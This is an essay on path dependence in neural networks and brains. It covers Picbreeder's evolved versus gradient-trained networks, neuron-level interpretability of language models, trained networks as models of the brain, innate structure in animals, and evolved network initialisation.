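Gradient descent has nothing to reuse at the start, but once a network has learned something, further training can build on it. Thomas Hannagan, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested this in 2021, in *Emergence of a Compositional Neural Code for Written Words*. They trained a vision network to classify pictures, then to recognise written words in any font, size or case. A limited set of units specialised in words, and disabling them damaged reading in particular. The researchers were modelling a theory that children learn to read by converting part of the brain's system for recognising objects and faces. The network matched the brain's reading area best when they gave some units privileged connections to the word outputs, so the reuse was partly a result of their design.

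Later work on language models suggests the same. Engineers usually train these models on a huge body of text and then fine-tune them, or train them a little more, for a particular purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons (units) of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in the earlier training.

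Reuse also happens within a single training run. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy". As training continued, it also came to respond to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Like the lung, the neuron took on a related function and ended up with one very different from its original.

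### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found that evolved networks were less messy than networks trained by gradient descent, the opposite of what we would expect if tinkering makes a mess. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents. The program then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections, and showed the offspring.

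One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network of the same layout and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the skull depend on the same units. Changing one weight can widen the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetry until its final layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such a network "fractured", because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and "entangled", because things that should vary independently interfere with each other.

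They attribute the difference to history. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of the pictures looked like a skull, and the later networks inherited it. Gradient descent went straight from random weights to the skull and learned the two halves separately. The network that reused an old part is tidier than the one trained by gradient descent. This is an unusually clear case of path dependence, since the networks solve the same problem but differ in how they got there.

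However, Picbreeder's visitors didn't select pictures the way natural selection would. They could see symmetry and liked it, and most of them weren't trying to reach a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used the same evolutionary method to breed networks towards fixed target pictures. Those networks had many more units and connections than the originals. The mess may therefore come from aiming at a fixed target, whichever method is used.

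The study covers three pictures, with a separate network for each, and Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain. A network that draws one skull gains little from learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model is trained on the same ideas in millions of contexts, so a single mechanism that handles them all may be useful. The evidence from language models is thin and mostly old. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply, correctly, that a model can start giving the right answers while remaining fractured inside, so right answers don't show whether a model is fractured.

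A tidy internal structure seems to help networks with further learning. Networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute the absolute value of a number, which gives a V-shaped graph. They built some by hand so that one weight controls the slope of both arms. They then retrained these networks and ordinary trained ones on positive numbers only, alternating between a new slope and the old one. The hand-built networks forgot much less about the negative numbers, although too big a change of slope could still break their symmetry. Picbreeder's networks had a similar advantage with pictures. Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting in new networks by adding a term to the loss that rewards copying a tidy network's internal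 structure. Gradient descent can therefore produce a better structure when the loss rewards it, at least if there is already one to copy.

### How messy are large networks?

Many people expected any system that nobody designed to be impossible to understand. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that there was no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that people could understand. He changed his mind largely because of a book by Uri Alon, who studied the orderly circuits inside cells.

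Researchers had found many neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, including one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Kumar and colleagues considered such neurons a likely consequence of fractured and entangled circuits.

Cammarata, who helped develop the older view, now thinks it rested on misread evidence. He blames the confusion in the image network on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7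 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how strong a response must be to count.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, have since measured what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language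 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the artificial features researchers had been extracting to replace them.

These results support one part of Dennett's observation and cast doubt on the other. Shone and Dunlap confirm that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so no single unit carries the fact. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. The units that Dennett took for noise may have had functions that nobody could identify at the time, although his networks were far smaller and may have worked differently.

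Understanding single neurons still leaves a lot to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at each step to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

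A network can also be both readable and fractured. The neuron studies mainly count against entanglement, because they test whether one neuron does several unrelated things. They don't show whether several mechanisms do the same thing. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello through a large collection of special cases. One rule updates three particular squares if a player has just moved to A4 and two neighbouring squares are occupied. That rule is easy to understand, but a person who knew the game would need only one rule for the whole board.

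## What do comparisons with trained networks show about the brain?

Neural networks attracted a lot of attention as models of the brain in the late 1980s. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Francis Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms seemed to promise a fresh approach to understanding how the brain computes, but he called most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". The article cites Jacob's essay.

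Crick said in a 1993 interview, Web of Stories' *Understanding the brain through reverse engineering*, that biology may have simple underlying principles but the results are often "very, very gadgety". He compared them to a modern car, which adds electric windows and spark-timing devices to the simple idea of an internal combustion engine. We know what a muffler does because people designed it, but nobody designed the brain, so scientists have to take it apart and work out what each piece does, as a company might with a rival's product. Crick mentioned neither Jacob nor neural networks here, but if the brain is full of gadgets, a network built on one simple principle could perform well and still work quite differently from the brain.

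In the same year as Crick's article, Dennett used evolution's opportunism as an argument for neural networks. He thought networks were more lifelike than rival AI programs, which people designed from the top down and which he considered too efficient to resemble a product of natural selection. His view is compatible with Crick's, because Dennett compared networks with hand-designed programs, while Crick compared them with the brain.

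Neuroscientists still don't know how much of the brain is made of ad hoc circuits. Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, considers the possibility that evolution builds such circuits from common components, with no common principles. At a 2019 symposium on the question, 90 per cent of attendees voted that different nervous systems probably share circuits and computations, but Gardner thinks there is too little evidence to decide.

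### Trained networks as a yardstick

*The brain as a probabilistic transducer* (2021) cites Crick for the point that engineers' need for networks that perform well can lead them away from biological realism. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask "Why" Questions of Minds and Brains* (2023), Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs describe a use for networks that doesn't require much realism. If researchers train a network only to do a certain task well, and it develops a feature that the brain also has, the feature may simply be a good way to do the task. If networks do the task equally well without the feature, the brain may owe it to something else, such as its evolutionary history. Jacob reasoned similarly when he compared octopus and vertebrate eyes, but researchers can train as many networks as they can afford.

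Dobs and colleagues had already applied this logic to faces. People have brain areas that respond mainly to faces, and it isn't obvious why a general visual system wouldn't be enough. In *Brain-Like Functional Specialization Emerges Spontaneously in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they trained one network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects and a third to do both. The first two each did poorly on the other's task. The third learned both tasks and developed largely separate systems for them, although nothing in its design required this. Disabling the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition.

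A separate face system may therefore be a good way to recognise both faces and objects, in which case no historical accident is needed to explain it. But the network acquired its face system through training, and the brain may have acquired its own differently. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them when they first see them. The task can explain why a separate face system is useful, but not how much of it evolved and how much the animal learned.

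Grid cells are a more doubtful case. Each of these nerve cells fires when an animal is at any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several teams trained networks to keep track of their position from their own movements and reported that some units developed similar patterns, which seemed to explain grid cells as a solution to navigation. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but the task alone was not enough to produce grid-like units, which appeared only with particular choices, especially about how the training target represented position.

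These choices matter because researchers can try many set-ups. If each set-up has a 5 per cent chance of producing a brain-like feature for reasons unrelated to the task, a team that tries 20 independent set-ups has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the feature at least once. A match is much more convincing when the feature appears under almost any reasonable set-up.

When networks don't develop a feature found in the brain, the researchers may have chosen the wrong task, so the result doesn't by itself show that the feature is due to evolutionary history. *Neuroscience needs evolution* criticises the habit of treating natural selection as a search for the best solutions to specific problems. A single brain system may help an animal in several ways at once. A network trained for only one of these functions could lack a feature that selection had shaped in every detail.

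In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer compares ordinary trained networks to submarines. A submarine moves underwater, as a fish does, but a biologist would learn little about fish by building one. To study how fins evolved, it would be better to build a robot fish and put its fins under similar evolutionary pressures. Grimmer mainly objects that engineers start with random weights and supply huge amounts of data, so their networks have to learn almost everything from experience. We can't infer from these networks' success whether people do the same.

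### How much do animals inherit?

Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Engineers had trained one system for answering questions about images on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for about a year to collect as many answers. Other animals have even less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups fostered by another species still dig like their biological parents.

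The human genome is far too small to list each of the brain's connections. At two bits per letter, it can hold about 6 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 17,000 connections, even if all of it described the brain. It must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain, and Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it helps in the same way as fitting a few data points with a straight line, which is less flexible than an elaborate curve through all of them but often predicts better.

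Zador also thinks that inherited structure and learning work together. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells that become active in particular places. The tendency to form such maps is inborn, but the rat has to learn each map. On this view, evolution has given the brain a better starting point than a network with random weights, so the network's slower learning doesn't necessarily mean that its learning method is worse.

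Newborn chicks are useful for testing this because researchers can control everything they see. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, he showed them this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall. The chicks tended to spend more time with their own object, even when he showed it from any of 11 new ranges of viewpoints.

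Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave networks the same visual experience as Wood's chicks. They copied the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated agent around it and recorded 10,000 images for each of Wood's four rearing conditions. The networks started with random weights and learned from these images without labels. Like the chicks, they learned to recognise objects from new viewpoints. Networks that used the timing of images as a clue to which ones belonged together also succeeded and failed at viewpoints similar to those where the chicks did.

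The networks had some help that the chicks didn't. To test the networks, Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled test images, then scored it on other test images. Some of the networks were also convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. This design in effect builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere.

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) instead used transformers, a type of network without this built-in assumption. The transformers grouped objects by colour before training, but grouped new objects by shape after training on 80,000 simulated views from a chamber with one rotating object. They failed to learn this when the researchers restricted where the simulated agent could look or move. A chick that walks around a single object sees it from thousands of angles,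 so it gets rich visual experience even in a bare chamber.

The training program also altered the colours of many images at random, which made colour less reliable and the network more likely to use shape. Pandey and colleagues found that a simulated human retina could replace these alterations. But an animal inherits its retina, so evolution would then be providing the help that the programmer had provided.

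The chick studies weaken the argument that animals learn about objects so quickly that they must inherit knowledge of them. They do less to weaken Zador's wider claim, which also covers behaviour such as walking and burrowing. Wood's experiment relied on an inborn behaviour, the tendency of chicks to stay close to the first object they see. The networks show that a chick could learn to recognise objects from these views, but the chick may still have inherited something that helps it learn.

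### Giving networks an evolutionary history

Researchers can also test the value of a head start by letting networks evolve before they learn. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, then selected parents by their performance. The offspring inherited the parents' weights from before this training, with small random changes. As in animals, what a parent learned affected its chance of having offspring but did not pass directly to them.

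In one task, the networks had to learn facts about various items, such as that a canary can fly. Networks without an evolutionary phase needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data, while those evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved networks' performance before training had not improved at all, so a test at that point would not have shown the benefit. In a second task, balancing a pole, evolved networks that had not yet had further training also did no better than untrained ones. Both kept the pole up for fewer than ten steps on average, while networks trained directly reached the maximum of 1,000.

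Evolution also changed the order in which networks learned. Ordinary networks learned broad distinctions, such as plants versus animals, before narrower ones, such as birds versus fish. Networks from late generations learned all these distinctions together. Midler and Pan Vazquez's result is another example of path dependence, because networks with different histories learned the same facts in different ways.

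Evolving the head start took about 40 million passes through the data, because each of the 4,000 generations had 100 networks and each network made 100 passes. The head start saved each later learner about 1,450 passes, so nearly 28,000 learners would have to use it before it saved as many passes as it took to evolve. A successful species has that many young, but an engineer who needs one network would do better to train it from scratch. The evolved networks also faced the same task as their ancestors, and evolution adjusted their weights directly, which genes can't do for a brain. The experiment supports Zador's claim that a good starting point speeds up learning, but it doesn't test the genomic bottleneck.

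Grimmer offers a simple reason for natural selection to favour fast learners. In his model, every failure at a task carries a risk of death, so a child has to survive each stage of learning to reach adulthood:

log *F* = Σ *L*(θₙ)

*F* is the probability of surviving childhood, θₙ is the brain's connections at stage *n*, and *L* is the logarithm of the probability of surviving that stage. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A child with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each of three stages has a 94 per cent chance of reaching adulthood. A child whose chances are 50, 90 and 99 per cent would end up slightly more capable, but has only a 45 per cent chance of reaching adulthood.

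Engineers usually judge a network by how well it performs at the end of training, whereas natural selection also depends on the mistakes an animal makes while it is learning. The brain that selection favors over the available alternatives could therefore perform worse in adulthood than one that was useless for its first few years.

### When machines do better

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could "crush human opponents" at chess and Go but couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. AI has since improved enormously at language and reasoning, and by late 2026 it was proving theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

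When a machine outperforms every person at a task, the human brain can't be the best possible system for that task, at least if "best" means the highest performance with no limits on size, energy or training. This holds whether evolution got stuck at a local optimum, selection for the skill was weak, or there was too little time for the skill to improve.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of evolved skill in perception and movement. He thought abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that we had not yet mastered it. If he was right, humans might become better at it with more time and the right selection pressure, whereas a species stuck at a local optimum could go much longer without improving.

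Language models are also trained on far more language than a person receives. Grimmer contrasts the roughly 100 million words a human learner receives with the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that developers often use to train current language models. At 20,000 words a day, a person would hear 100 million words in about 14 years and a trillion in about 137,000 years. The brain needs much less data to learn a language, although part of the gap exists because language models also learn many other languages and a vast range of facts.

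Grimmer suggests that we should also count the language our ancestors heard. At 20,000 words a day over 100,000 years, that comes to 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. This comparison overstates the similarity, because training adjusts a model's weights in response to the text itself, whereas our ancestors passed on genes, not a record of what they heard. What they heard could influence selection only by affecting who survived and had children, which carries much less information than the words themselves.

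If a machine outperformed people while using the same amount of experience and energy, that would be better evidence that the brain is poorly designed for its circumstances. Even then, its advantage might come from faster or more reliable components. To isolate the effect of tinkering, researchers would have to compare two systems with the same components, resources and task but different histories. The experiment with the Picbreeder skull came close to such a comparison, and the network with the longer history had the tidier design. Nobody has made one for a whole brain.
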